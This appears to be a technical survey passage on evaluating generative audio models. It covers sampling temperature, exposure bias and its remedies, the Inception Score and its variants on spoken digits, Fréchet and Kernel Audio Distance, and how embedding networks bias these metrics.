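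None of these methods change the reported NLL, because it is computed from the original probabilities. In the 1-in-10,000 example, removing the values that never occur in real audio would raise the share of intact clips from 20 percent to 100 percent, with the same reported NLL. An NLL computed from truncated probabilities would usually be useless, since it becomes infinite the first time a real recording contains a removed value. Discarding finished clips by their likelihood, as Goel and colleagues did before computing automatic scores on SC09, also changes the output but not the NLL.

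### What temperature does to audio

For raw waveforms, the best evidence favors sampling from the model's probabilities without changing them. *Deep Voice* (2017) describes trials of direct sampling, temperature sampling, top-k sampling, choosing the most likely value and choosing the average value in a text-to-speech system with a WaveNet-like model. Once the model had converged, only direct sampling produced high-quality speech. Temperature sampling had been better early in training, when the predicted probabilities were presumably less accurate. The paper gives no ratings for this comparison, but the result fits the earlier point that consonants such as "s" need randomness.

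Systems that generate larger units of speech behave differently. In *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio*, Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) converted speech into sequences drawn from a set of 50, 100 or 200 learned units, trained a language model on them, and synthesized speech from its output. They transcribed the generated speech and found two reference temperatures for each system, one at which the transcripts were as predictable as real text and another, usually higher, at which they were as varied as real text. People then rated how meaningful the speech was from 1 to 5.

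For speech generated without a prompt, one system with 200 units scored 3.72 at the first temperature and 2.11 at the second. It ranked first among the unsupervised systems at one temperature and sixth at the other, although the top six scores at the second temperature were all between 2.11 and 2.31, too close for the exact order to mean much. Lowering the temperature too far also made some systems repeat words within a sentence. Lakhotia and colleagues therefore compared systems by their whole curve of quality against diversity instead of at a single temperature.

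Other speech experiments found smaller trade-offs:

| Source | Temperatures | Effect of a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| *F-Actor* (2026), spoken dialogue | 0.6 to 1.0 | Livelier, more coherent dialogue; slightly lower predicted quality and more word errors |
| *DiTAR* (2025), text-to-speech | 0 to 1 | Word errors rose from 1.62 to 1.69 percent; similarity to the target voice rose from 0.719 to 0.727 |
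| *MAD Speech* (2024), speech generation | 0.7 to 0.9 | Voices became more varied; gender balance and background noise barely changed |

In the *MAD Speech* experiment, the voices were more varied at 0.9 than at 0.8 in 45 of 64 sets of utterances, but more varied at 0.7 than at 0.8 in only 12.

Typical sampling has less support in music than in text. Meister and colleagues found that it roughly matched top-k and nucleus sampling on the quality of summaries and stories, and reduced repetition. In *On the Typicality of Musical Sequences*, Bjare and Lattner (2022) tested it on folk melodies written as notes. They measured how unlikely each note was under the model, and plain sampling matched the pattern of these values in human melodies more closely than typical sampling did. They ran no listening test, so listeners might still prefer the melodies that typical sampling produces.

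### How much harm does exposure bias do?

During training, an autoregressive model predicts each step from real audio, but during generation it predicts from its own earlier output. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Researchers agree that it exists but disagree about how much damage it does.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, borrowed a pair of bounds from research on imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average avoidable error per step on real contexts. Over $T$ steps of generation, the total error $R$ then satisfies

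$$T\varepsilon \le R \le T^2\varepsilon.$$

The lower bound is for the case where errors don't accumulate, and the upper bound is for the case where each error can spoil every later step. For a one-second clip, the upper bound is 16,000 times the lower. Teacher-forced NLL reflects only $\varepsilon$, so it can't show where a model falls between the two bounds.

Arora and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a text model, using a fine-tuned copy in place of the true distribution. They describe the growth of errors as nearly quadratic, but the total error was only 39 percent above the lower bound with plain sampling, and 61 to 70 percent above it with methods that search for likely text. Errors therefore accumulated much more slowly than in the worst case, which would have been hundreds of times the lower bound for passages of up to 512 tokens.

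He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, were more skeptical about exposure bias. They gave a text model either real text or its own text to continue. The scores for the two kinds of continuation differed by less than 1 percent at every opening length from 20 to 60 words. Serious exposure bias should have made the continuations of real text much better, and increasingly so as the opening got longer. Even when given real text with its words shuffled, the model went back to writing fairly sensible sentences. In terms of the earlier example, text models seem to have a high chance of recovery.

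A raw-audio model takes far more steps than this, and several results suggest that exposure bias is worse in audio. Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025), in *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, trained models to turn noisy speech into the codec tokens of clean speech. They tested the models with the correct earlier tokens as context, and with the tokens the models had generated themselves. They also tried turning off teacher forcing for the last five rounds of training.

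| Tokens | Correct context | Own context | Own context, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3 | 37.5 | 24.0 |
| DAC | 27.3 | 56.0 | 31.7 |
| WavLM (speech content) | 20.8 | 27.7 | 22.8 |

The numbers are word error rates in percent. With EnCodec and DAC tokens, the error rates about doubled when the model had to rely on its own output instead of the correct earlier tokens. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the correct tokens contain information about the clean speech that the model is supposed to recover. But the extra training removed 70 to 85 percent of the gap, so most of it was avoidable. Listeners' quality ratings, as predicted by software, barely changed, falling from 3.17 to 3.15 for EnCodec.

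Pasini, Nistal and colleagues tested for accumulation more directly in *Continuous Autoregressive Models with Noise Augmentation Avoid Error Accumulation* (2024). They generated 20 seconds of music and measured the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) of each half, where lower is better. GIVT, an existing model, got worse, from 0.865 in the first half to 0.931 in the second. When they added noise to its training inputs, it scored 0.514 and 0.511. The noise removed the drift, but it improved the first half by much more than the size of that drift. Either errors were already building up in the first half, or the noise helped for some other reason.

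These results don't transfer directly to SaShiMi or WaveNet. Pasini and colleagues' models feed back about 12 sets of continuous numbers per second, and these numbers can drift by tiny amounts. An 8-bit waveform model prevents that kind of drift by feeding back one of 256 exact levels, but it feeds back a level 16,000 times per second.

### When the model itself is the problem

Poor long clips can also come from a model that can't represent the data. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) that if some setting of the model's parameters matches the true distribution exactly, maximum likelihood finds a good setting with enough data, and the error over whole sequences doesn't have to grow with their length. If no setting matches, maximum likelihood can choose one whose error is larger than the lowest achievable error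 by a factor proportional to sequence length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) similarly attributes the problem to architecture, data and optimization more than to next-step prediction itself.

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve feedback. With probability $1/H$, every value in a sequence of length $H$ is 1. Otherwise, the values are fair coin flips. One parameter controls the predictions in both cases. Setting it to 0 gives the coin flips exactly the right probabilities and fails only in the rare case where every value is 1. But the log loss in that case grows with $H$, so maximum likelihood sets the parameter to 1, which slightly biases every coin flip. Over a whole sequence, these biases add up to a clear error.

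No value in this example depends on earlier ones, so the model's mistakes can't affect later values. A clip that sounds bad is therefore not proof of exposure bias. For a simple class of models with two possible values per step, Jiang and colleagues also give a practical algorithm that reduces the worst-case factor from about $H$ to about $\sqrt{H}$. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, they prove that no efficient algorithm restricted to the same models can do better in general.

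### Remedies in audio

The oldest remedy in waveform models is to add noise to the context during training, so that the model learns to predict from imperfect audio. *LPCNet* (2018) does this on the mu-law scale, which makes the noise louder where the speech is louder. In *RawNet* (2019), adding noise reduced clicks but introduced a faint buzz in silent passages, which needed a separate filter. *Neural Speech Synthesis on a Shoestring* (2022) reports that exposure bias is worse in smaller models, and that starting the network from the state left by a random earlier sequence helps.

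Newer systems disturb the context in other ways. *Continuous-Token Diffusion for Speaker-Referenced TTS in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) blanks out random past frames, and *AudioCALM* (2026) combines noise with a second perturbation meant to imitate the drift of generated audio. *Masked Autoregressive Speech Enhancement with Continuous Neural Audio Codec Representations* (2026) instead removes small errors by rounding each generated frame to the nearest codec value before feeding it back.

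A more direct remedy is to train on the model's own output. Scheduled sampling replaces real values in the context with the model's predictions, increasingly often as training continues. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* shows that this objective can lead to the wrong distribution even with unlimited data. For example, the context may sound like the start of "nine" while the model must predict the rest of a recording of "five", so the model learns to rely less on its context. *Professor Forcing* (2016) avoids that conflict by training a second network to distinguish teacher-forced from free-running behavior, and training the generator to make the two indistinguishable.

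Variants of scheduled sampling have nevertheless worked in speech. *GenTSE* (2025) takes the predicted tokens from a frozen copy of the model, which keeps training stable. The copy predicts from real contexts, though, so its tokens contain single-step errors but not the drift that builds up over a long clip.

Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap between training and inference in LM-based TTS models*, fed a text-to-speech model its own tokens over several passes while keeping the first part of each real recording. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this lowered the word error rate from 6.23 to 4.21 percent on LibriSpeech, but only from 4.83 to 4.64 percent on a set of clips under ten seconds. The larger gain on longer speech is consistent with errors accumulating as the model generates. When they stopped keeping the real opening, the LibriSpeech error rate rose to 7.25 percent,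 worse than with teacher forcing alone.

A system can also catch failures during generation. The WaveNet system with the 46 noisy utterances compared the loudness of each new segment of 4,000 audio samples with that of a conventional vocoder's output. If the two differed too much, it generated the segment again under tighter constraints, up to three times. Like a decoding method, this can fix a clip without changing the model's NLL. Training with noise, however, changes the model and could even worsen its NLL on clean recordings, because the model learns to rely less on fine details of the context.

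## Inception Score and its variants

Unlike NLL, the Inception Score (IS) is computed entirely from a model's generated clips. Real recordings affect the score only because the classifier used to compute it was trained on them.

Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the classifier's probabilities for the ten digits given clip $x$, and let $p(y)$ be the average of those probabilities over all the generated clips. Then

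$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big).$$

The score is high when the prediction for each clip differs a lot from the average prediction. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that the exponent is the mutual information between the clip and its class, which is a difference of two entropies:

$$\ln \text{IS} = H(y) - H(y\mid x).$$

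$H(y)$ is largest when the generator uses all classes equally often, and $H(y\mid x)$ is zero when the classifier is certain about every clip. Mutual information is never negative, so IS is at least 1. $H(y)$ can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, so IS can't exceed the number of classes, which is 10 for spoken digits. A score of 1 means every clip gets the same prediction, either because the clips are all the same digit or because they are all equally unrecognizable.

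### Worked examples with ten digits

Suppose a generator has one perfect recording of each digit and only repeats those ten recordings, each equally often. The classifier assigns probability 1 to the correct digit every time, so $H(y\mid x)=0$ and $H(y)=\ln 10$. The score is 10, the maximum.

Now take a generator with thousands of different voices that uses all ten digits equally often. The classifier gives each clip a probability of 0.9 for one digit and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the remaining nine. The entropy of each prediction is

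$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{9} \approx 0.545,$$

so the score is $e^{2.303-0.545}\approx 5.8$. A small doubt about every clip costs more than total confusion about a few. If the classifier were certain about nine clips in ten and had no idea about the tenth, the score would be $10^{0.9}$, or about 7.9.

Barratt and Sharma recommend leaving out the exponential, which serves only to make the values easier to compare. Without it, the repeating generator scores 3.32 bits and the varied one 2.54 bits. So the varied generator's clips carry about three quarters of the possible information about the digit, although its IS is only 58 percent of the maximum.

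### The modified score and the AM score

Gurumurthy, Sarvadevabhatla and Babu (2017), in *DeLiGAN*, introduced a modified Inception Score (mIS) to measure variety within a class:

$$\text{mIS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x')\big)\big]\Big),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two outputs that the classifier puts in the same class. The generator with one recording per digit now gets 1, the lowest possible score. On the ten categories of CIFAR-10 photographs, the image generators that Gurumurthy and colleagues tested scored between 1.2 and 3.6.

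This works only if different outputs from one class get different predictions. A good digit classifier gives nearly the same prediction for every clear "five", whoever says it, so a generator with thousands of clear voices would also score close to 1. Unclear clips that the classifier confuses with "nine" or "four" would raise the score.

The version used on SC09 is different again. In the formula that Kong and colleagues give, $x$ and $x'$ can be any two generated clips, and nine pairs in ten then contain two different digits. Expanding the average gives

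$$\ln \text{mIS} = \ln \text{IS} + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y)\,\|\,p(y\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The extra term has no upper limit and depends mostly on how little probability the classifier assigns to the wrong digits. Raising the probability on one digit from 0.9, as in the example above, to 0.99 increases IS from 5.8 to 9.2 and mIS from about 34 to 422. Neither score would change if the generator could produce only one recording of each digit. On SC09, mIS mainly measures the classifier's confidence and exaggerates differences between high confidence levels, although Kong and colleagues describe it as a measure of within-class diversity.

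The AM score deals with another fault. IS is highest when the classes are equally common, even if they aren't equally common in the training data. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) therefore replaces the entropy of the average prediction with a comparison to the training set:

$$\text{AM} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{train}}(y)\,\|\,p(y)\big) + H(y\mid x).$$

Here $p_{\text{train}}(y)$ is the classifier's average prediction for the training recordings. A lower AM score is better, and the minimum is 0. If two thirds of the training recordings were of the word "zero", reproducing this proportion would lower a generator's IS but would not worsen its AM score.

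The digits in SC09 are about equally common, so the correction makes little difference there. When the training digits and the generated digits are both evenly spread, the first term is zero and IS equals $10\,e^{-\text{AM}}$. Kong and colleagues' results fit this formula almost exactly:

| Clips | AM score | IS predicted from AM | IS measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveGAN | 0.796 | 4.51 | 4.53 |
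| DiffWave | 0.636 | 5.29 | 5.30 |
| Real test recordings | 0.166 | 8.47 | 8.47 |

So when IS and the AM score favor the same model on SC09, the second score adds almost no evidence.

### Repetition, memorization and scores above real speech

Donahue and colleagues point out two trivial ways to get a high IS, one of which is to output a single example of each class, like the generator with ten recordings. IS does detect missing classes. In a synthetic test in *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets*, the score generally fell as the researchers removed more classes. But if the classifier's only classes are those the generator is meant to produce, the score can't detect missing variants within a class. The usual image classifier has a slight advantage here because its 1,000 categories include many breeds of dog, so it can distinguish some of the variety among a generator's dogs.

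A generator can also get a high IS by replaying its training data. Donahue and colleagues' classifier gave the SC09 training recordings an IS of 9.18 and the test recordings 8.01. Both sets contain the same kind of real digits, but the classifier was trained on the training recordings and gave more confident predictions for them. A generator that replayed them would therefore score 9.18, while a perfect generator of new digits should score about 8. For this reason, Donahue and colleagues treat any score above 8 as evidence of overfitting.

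The gap between training and test scores depends on the classifier. With the one Kong and colleagues trained, the training and test recordings scored 8.48 and 8.47, so a generator that replayed its training data would score almost the same as the test set. Goel and colleagues, using a different classifier, found 8.56 and 8.33.

A generator can also score above real speech without memorizing anything. Barratt and Sharma give a one-dimensional example in which the data come from two overlapping bell curves centered at −1 and +1. The classifier becomes more certain the farther a value is from zero, so the generator with the highest possible IS outputs only values infinitely far to the left and right. The true distribution scores lower because many of its values lie in the overlap. For spoken digits, a generator might raise its score by leaving out mumbled words, strong accents and background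 noise.

A similar effect may explain a recent result on SC09. In *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation*, Makarov and Gerkmann (2026) used the gradient of a digit classifier to steer a diffusion model toward a chosen digit as it generated each clip. This raised IS from 7.82 to 8.65, higher than either of the real-data scores that Goel and colleagues measured. Predicted listener ratings also improved slightly, from 3.10 to 3.26, but the Fréchet Audio Distance from real recordings worsened from 0.84 to 1.02. Separate classifiers guided the generation and computed IS, but both had learned to recognize the same ten digits. Makarov and Gerkmann added the other two measures partly because IS and its variants depend on one particular classifier.

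### How much the classifier matters

Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs with three versions of the Inception classifier. The versions were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 75.6 to 77.7 percent, but gave Inception Scores of 9.74, 10.85 and 11.24. Differences this large could account for many published improvements.

WaveGAN's published scores on SC09 vary too. Donahue and colleagues report 4.67, Kong and colleagues 4.53, and Goel and colleagues 4.90. They used different classifiers and different numbers of clips, from about 1,000 to 50,000. A small set gives a slightly low score on average, because the evaluator estimates $p(y)$ from the same clips compared with it. With ten digits and 1,000 clips, this bias is less than half a percent. It is larger for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When Barratt and Sharma split 50,000 images into 20 groups and averaged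 their scores, the result fell from 9.91 to 9.81.

"A Note on the Inception Score" objects to using a classifier trained on one dataset to score models trained on another. The ten classes that the ImageNet classifier predicted most often for CIFAR-10 photographs included "milk can" and "moving van", neither of which is a CIFAR-10 category. Its predictions had an average entropy of 4.7 bits on these photographs, closer to the 6.5 bits for random pixels than to the 2.0 bits for ImageNet photographs. Researchers who evaluate audio models on SC09 avoid this problem by training the classifier on that dataset's spoken digits.

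Even with a matched classifier, outputs can score well without looking or sounding real, which is the metric's most serious weakness. Barratt and Sharma started from random pixels and repeatedly changed them to raise the classifier's probability for a chosen class, taking the 1,000 classes in turn. The resulting images still looked like noise but scored 986 out of a possible 1,000, when the best published models scored about 10. Images from a GAN scored 900 after the same procedure but looked no more natural than before.

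Barratt and Sharma warn that using IS to choose settings or decide when to stop training also selects for such outputs, though less directly. Donahue and colleagues used IS to decide when to stop training and which models to test with listeners. The effect was probably small in their case, since WaveGAN's training never uses the digit classifier.

### Noise and the musical-note experiment

The IS formula does not penalize hiss, clicks or a metallic voice if the classifier still recognizes the digit. Noise may also disrupt the classifier's predictions even when people can easily hear the digit through it.

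In *Comparing Representations for Audio Synthesis Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Nistal, Lattner and Richard (2020) found errors in both directions. They trained GANs on one-second notes from acoustic instruments and computed one IS with a pitch classifier and another with an instrument classifier. The GANs discussed below also received the target pitch as input.

| Notes | Pitch IS | Instrument IS | What the researchers heard |
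|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 12.5 | 4.0 | – |
| GAN generating mel spectrograms | 12.3 | 3.8 | Unclear pitches, unfaithful instrument sounds |
| GAN generating waveforms | 3.4 | 2.1 | Noise, but clear pitches and instruments |

The GAN that generated mel spectrograms, which space frequency bands roughly as human hearing does, did almost as well as real recordings on both scores, despite faults that the researchers could easily hear. The waveform GAN scored badly even though its notes were recognizable. The listening tests were informal, but Nistal and colleagues conclude that the two scores are not very reliable measures of overall quality.

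### WaveGAN against SpecGAN

Donahue and colleagues ran a larger comparison on SC09, with paid listeners. Besides WaveGAN, they trained SpecGAN, which generates a spectrogram without phase as a 128-by-128 image. They then used Griffin-Lim to estimate the phase and produce the sound. For each model, the table shows the version with the highest IS.

| | IS | Digits labeled correctly | Sound quality (1–5) | Ease of understanding (1–5) | Speaker diversity (1–5) |
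|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real test recordings | 8.01 | 95% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| WaveGAN | 4.67 | 58% | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| SpecGAN | 6.03 | 66% | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

SpecGAN had the higher IS, and people also identified its digits more often. But they rated WaveGAN higher for sound quality and speaker diversity, and rated the two models equally easy to understand. The IS ranking therefore matched the ranking by how recognizable the digits were, which is close to what IS measures, but not the rankings by sound quality or speaker diversity.

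Each model's ratings came from 300 batches of ten clips. The published spread of the ratings is 0.8 to 1.1 points. Those figures are probably standard deviations, in which case chance can't easily explain the differences in sound quality and diversity.

The labeling accuracy is less independent of IS than it looks. The models generated digits without being given a label, so a listener's answer counted as correct if it matched the classifier's label. Donahue's group also told Goel and colleagues that, for each digit, listeners heard the clips the classifier labeled most confidently. The ratings therefore cover only each model's most recognizable clips, whereas IS is computed over all of its output.

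Donahue and colleagues suggest that the lossy conversion from spectrogram to sound may be the main reason for SpecGAN's poor ratings. The network could have learned the digits better than WaveGAN but lost that advantage in the conversion. Their classifier also converts each clip into a spectrogram without phase before analyzing it, so it is poorly suited to detecting errors in the estimated phase. They acknowledge that this may favor SpecGAN. Conversion loss is a plausible explanation for the sound quality ratings but a less obvious one for the speaker diversity ratings, unless the distortion made different voices sound alike. Asking people to rate real recordings passed through the same conversion would test this explanation directly.

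IS also depends heavily on the kind of speech used to train the classifier. In the same experiment, Donahue and colleagues scored a version of SC09 made with a conventional speech synthesizer. It got 5.02, a full point below SpecGAN, even though the synthesizer was given the exact digits to say. The classifier was presumably less certain about synthetic voices because it was trained on real ones.

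### Checking for repeated and copied clips

Because repetition and memorization can both inflate IS, Donahue and colleagues added a check for each. For 1,000 clips from each model, they measured the average distance from each clip to its nearest neighbor among the other 999, which would be zero for a generator that produces only ten distinct recordings. They also measured the average distance from each clip to the nearest training recording, which would be zero for a model that replays its training data. They divided both distances by the values for real test recordings, so a result of 1 matches the value for real speech outside the training set.

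| | Distance to nearest clip in the same set | Distance to nearest training recording |
|---|---|---|
| Real training recordings | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Real test recordings | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| WaveGAN | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| SpecGAN | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Neither model's IS seems to come from repeating clips or copying the training recordings. By the first distance, SpecGAN's clips are more varied than WaveGAN's, but listeners judged WaveGAN's speakers to be more varied. Noise may be part of the reason, because two noisy clips can be far apart even if the same voice says the same word in both. Noise would also increase the distance to the training recordings, so a model that copied them and added enough noise could pass the second check.

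Donahue and colleagues measured these distances between spectrograms instead of waveforms, which partly avoids the small-shift problem that Theis and colleagues found in nearest-neighbor checks. But moving a word by a tenth of a second would still change its spectrogram a lot, so a model that stored shifted copies of its training clips could pass the check.

Theis and colleagues also argue that even a perfect distance measure could miss overfitting, because a model can overfit without copying anything. For example, it might generate new clips in only a small fraction of the voices that real speakers have, without any clip being close to a training recording. Looking at outputs can't reveal such a gap, they say, because anyone can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible outputs.

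## Fréchet distances between real and generated audio

Unlike the Inception Score, a Fréchet distance compares generated clips with real ones directly. It is zero when the two sets have the same average features and the same spread, and it has no upper limit.

### From two sets of clips to one number

After computing embeddings for both sets of clips with the same trained network, the evaluator calculates each set's mean embedding $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. A mean and a covariance matrix define a Gaussian, so this amounts to fitting one Gaussian to the real clips ($r$) and another to the generated clips ($g$). The distance between them is

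$$\text{FD} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\,(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big),$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term grows when the generated clips differ from the real ones on average. The second grows when they vary too much, too little or in the wrong directions. Some papers call this whole expression the squared distance.

With a single feature, the covariance matrix is just the variance $\sigma^2$, and the formula becomes

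$$\text{FD} = (\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2.$$

If the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the real clips, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the generated ones, the distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. If the features are uncorrelated, the full distance is the sum of the distances for each feature.

### FID, FAD and other names

FID and FAD use the same formula but different networks. FAD originally used VGGish instead of a digit classifier. VGGish is a general sound classifier trained on YouTube soundtracks, and it turns each second of audio into 128 numbers. *A Survey of Deep Learning Audio Generation Methods* (2024) describes the Fréchet DeepSpeech Distance, which uses a speech-recognition network.

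Names for these distances vary between papers. *AudioGAR* (2026) uses "FAD" for the distance computed with VGGish and "FD" for the one computed with PANNs, a family of classifiers trained on 527 kinds of sound. Other researchers use the name FAD for every network and add a suffix to identify the network, as in FAD-CLAP. CLAP networks learn to match recordings with written descriptions.

Fréchet distances computed with different networks can't be compared. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) used several networks to score the same clips from Suno v3.5, a commercial music generator. The distance was 58.7 with the encoder of the EnCodec codec, 1.6 with VGGish, 0.24 with a CLAP trained on music, and 0.00005 with PANNs. Rescaling wouldn't make the values comparable, because the networks also rank systems differently.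 Similarly, FIDs that different groups report on SC09 are comparable only if the groups used the same digit classifier.

Even when two Fréchet distances can be compared, the size of the difference between them is hard to interpret. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) points out that listeners may not notice a statistically significant difference in an unbounded distance.

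### Different distributions at distance zero

The formula uses only means and covariances, so it can't distinguish two distributions that share them. Suppose a feature equals −1 for every real recording of "five" and +1 for every real recording of "nine", and the two words are equally common. The feature then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a generator's clips follow a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, their Fréchet distance from the real recordings is zero. Yet 38 percent of the generated clips lie between −0.5 and +0.5, where there are no real recordings, and some of them might sound halfway between "five" and "nine".

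FID on SC09 may be particularly exposed to this problem, because a digit classifier learns to separate the ten words, and its embeddings probably form ten clusters. General audio networks don't produce Gaussian embeddings either. In *KAD*, Chung, Eu and colleagues (2025) plotted VGGish embeddings of everyday sounds beside random draws from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, and the real embeddings had a much more irregular shape. The plot shows that the Gaussian assumption is wrong, but not how often this changes the ranking of two models.

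### Why small sets score worse

A Fréchet distance computed from few clips is usually too high. The means of two small sets differ by chance even if the sets come from the same distribution, and the formula squares the difference, so these errors add to the distance instead of canceling out. Modrzejewski and colleagues explain that the estimated covariances also bias the distance, even though they are correct on average, because the formula isn't linear in them.

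The bias can be large. Suppose both sets come from the same Gaussian, with $d$ uncorrelated features that each have a standard deviation of 1. The true distance is zero, but with $N$ embeddings in each set, and $N$ much larger than $d$, the average estimate is about

$$\frac{2d}{N}+\frac{d(d+1)}{2N}.$$

The first term comes from errors in the means and the second from errors in the covariances. With 128 features, as in VGGish, 1,000 embeddings per set give an average distance of about 8.5, and 10,000 give about 0.85. A real network's features are correlated and have different scales, so the bias will be different, but it also shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

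Chung and colleagues measured how FAD changes with the number of generated clips by comparing 1,045 real recordings with 100 to 3,839 clips from the text-to-audio model AudioLDM. The excess in FAD due to the limited number of clips roughly halved each time that number doubled. They note that a researcher could therefore improve a model's published score just by generating more clips.

*Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (Gui, Gamper and colleagues, 2023) proposes computing the distance at several set sizes and extrapolating to an infinite set. For example, if the distance is 2.0 with 1,000 clips and 1.5 with 2,000, and the bias is inversely proportional to the number of clips, the extrapolated distance is 1.0. A simpler precaution when comparing models is to use the same number of clips for each, though the estimates will still be noisy and the biases may not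 be exactly equal.

### Kernel Audio Distance

Chung and colleagues' own replacement, the Kernel Audio Distance (KAD), removes both the Gaussian assumption and the bias. It measures the similarity of two embeddings with a kernel,

$$k(a,b)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls toward 0 as they move apart. Here $\sigma$ is the median distance between pairs of real embeddings. If $x$ and $x'$ are two real clips and $y$ and $y'$ are two generated ones, then

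$$\text{KAD}=100\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]\Big).$$

This is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the earlier comparison of training objectives, multiplied by 100. If the two sets have the same distribution, a real clip is as similar to a generated clip as to another real one, so the terms cancel. With this kernel, they cancel only in that case.

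In the example with "five" and "nine", with $\sigma=1$, the average similarity is 0.568 between two real clips, 0.577 between two generated clips, and 0.551 between a real and a generated clip. KAD is therefore about 4.4, while the Fréchet distance is zero.

The estimate leaves out comparisons of a clip with itself, which makes it correct on average for any number of clips. It can be slightly negative. In the AudioLDM experiment, KAD stayed near its final value at every set size. It varied more from one small set to another, but this variation was no larger than FAD's bias.

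KAD is also faster to compute. With 2,048 features and 10,000 clips, KAD took half a second on an ordinary processor and FAD took two seconds. This difference rarely matters, because generating 10,000 clips takes much longer than computing either metric.

Chung and colleagues compared both metrics with listeners' ratings of nine systems from a 2023 competition in generating sound effects. KAD's best rank correlation with the ratings was −0.93 and FAD's was −0.80; both are negative because lower distances are better. With nine systems, that difference could easily be due to chance. KAD still depends on the network, the reference recordings and the choice of $\sigma$.

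### Which real recordings to use

A Fréchet distance scores generated audio by its similarity to the reference recordings, whatever their quality. On SC09, a generator that produced spoken digits in studio quality could have a worse FID than one that reproduced the recordings' background noise.

Gui and colleagues found that low-quality reference sets weaken FAD's agreement with listeners. In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025) name MusicCaps, a standard set of captioned music clips, as a common example of such a set. Some of its captions describe the recording itself as low quality. Huang and colleagues instead used 4,230 popular songs as the reference set, and got similar results with a private collection of licensed music.

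Better reference recordings can't make FAD reflect listeners' preferences once generated music sounds better than those recordings. In Grötschla and colleagues' survey, listeners preferred the output of three commercial systems to the real tracks in the study's reference dataset. If such a system's output became more like those tracks, FAD would improve even though listeners might like the music less.

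The reference set also affects the score of a model that copies its training data. If the reference is the training set, a generator that replays the whole set has a distance of zero, while a perfect generator of new clips has a small positive distance because of sampling error. With a separate test set as the reference, the two generators score about the same, so the distance doesn't reveal the copying.

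These distances normally can't score a single clip, because one embedding has no covariance. Long pieces are a partial exception, since VGGish produces an embedding for each second and the evaluator can fit a Gaussian to a single song. Gui and colleagues report that this per-song FAD can identify outliers. A one-second spoken digit, however, yields only one embedding. Scoring clips individually generally requires software trained to predict listeners' ratings.

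### What each network ignores

If a network gives a clip almost the same embedding before and after some change, no distance between embeddings can detect that change, however audible it is. The network's training largely determines which changes go undetected. A speech recognizer, for example, learns to produce the same transcript with or without background noise.

Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, tested six networks on 2,620 recordings of read speech and 2,000 five-second environmental sounds. He altered every clip in the same way and computed FAD between the originals and the altered versions. Four groups of alterations tested different things:

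- **Mild variation:** pitch shifts of one or two semitones, and playback 10 percent faster or slower. Listeners usually accept such changes, so a good measure should barely react.
- **Signal damage:** added white noise, removal of high frequencies, and echo.
- **Changed character:** pitch shifts of four or eight semitones, and changes in resonance that can make a sound seem to come from a different source.
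- **Scrambled order:** playing clips backward, or cutting them into pieces of 0.1 to 1 second and shuffling the pieces.

The networks' FAD values differ in scale by a factor of more than 100, so Jeong divided each network's $\log(1+\text{FAD})$ values by the highest of them. In the table, the first score column shows tolerance and the other three show sensitivity, so higher is better in all four.

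| Network | Training task | Mild variation | Signal damage | Changed character | Scrambled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | Filling in hidden parts of a sound | 0.645 | 0.463 | 0.300 | 0.238 |
| EnCodec | Compression | 0.851 | 0.450 | 0.254 | 0.042 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | Self-supervised learning | 0.767 | 0.420 | 0.294 | 0.170 |
| VGGish | Sound classification | 0.580 | 0.380 | 0.445 | 0.140 |
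| CLAP | Matching sounds to text | 0.694 | 0.309 | 0.261 | 0.238 |
| Whisper | Speech recognition | 0.889 | 0.147 | 0.119 | 0.495 |

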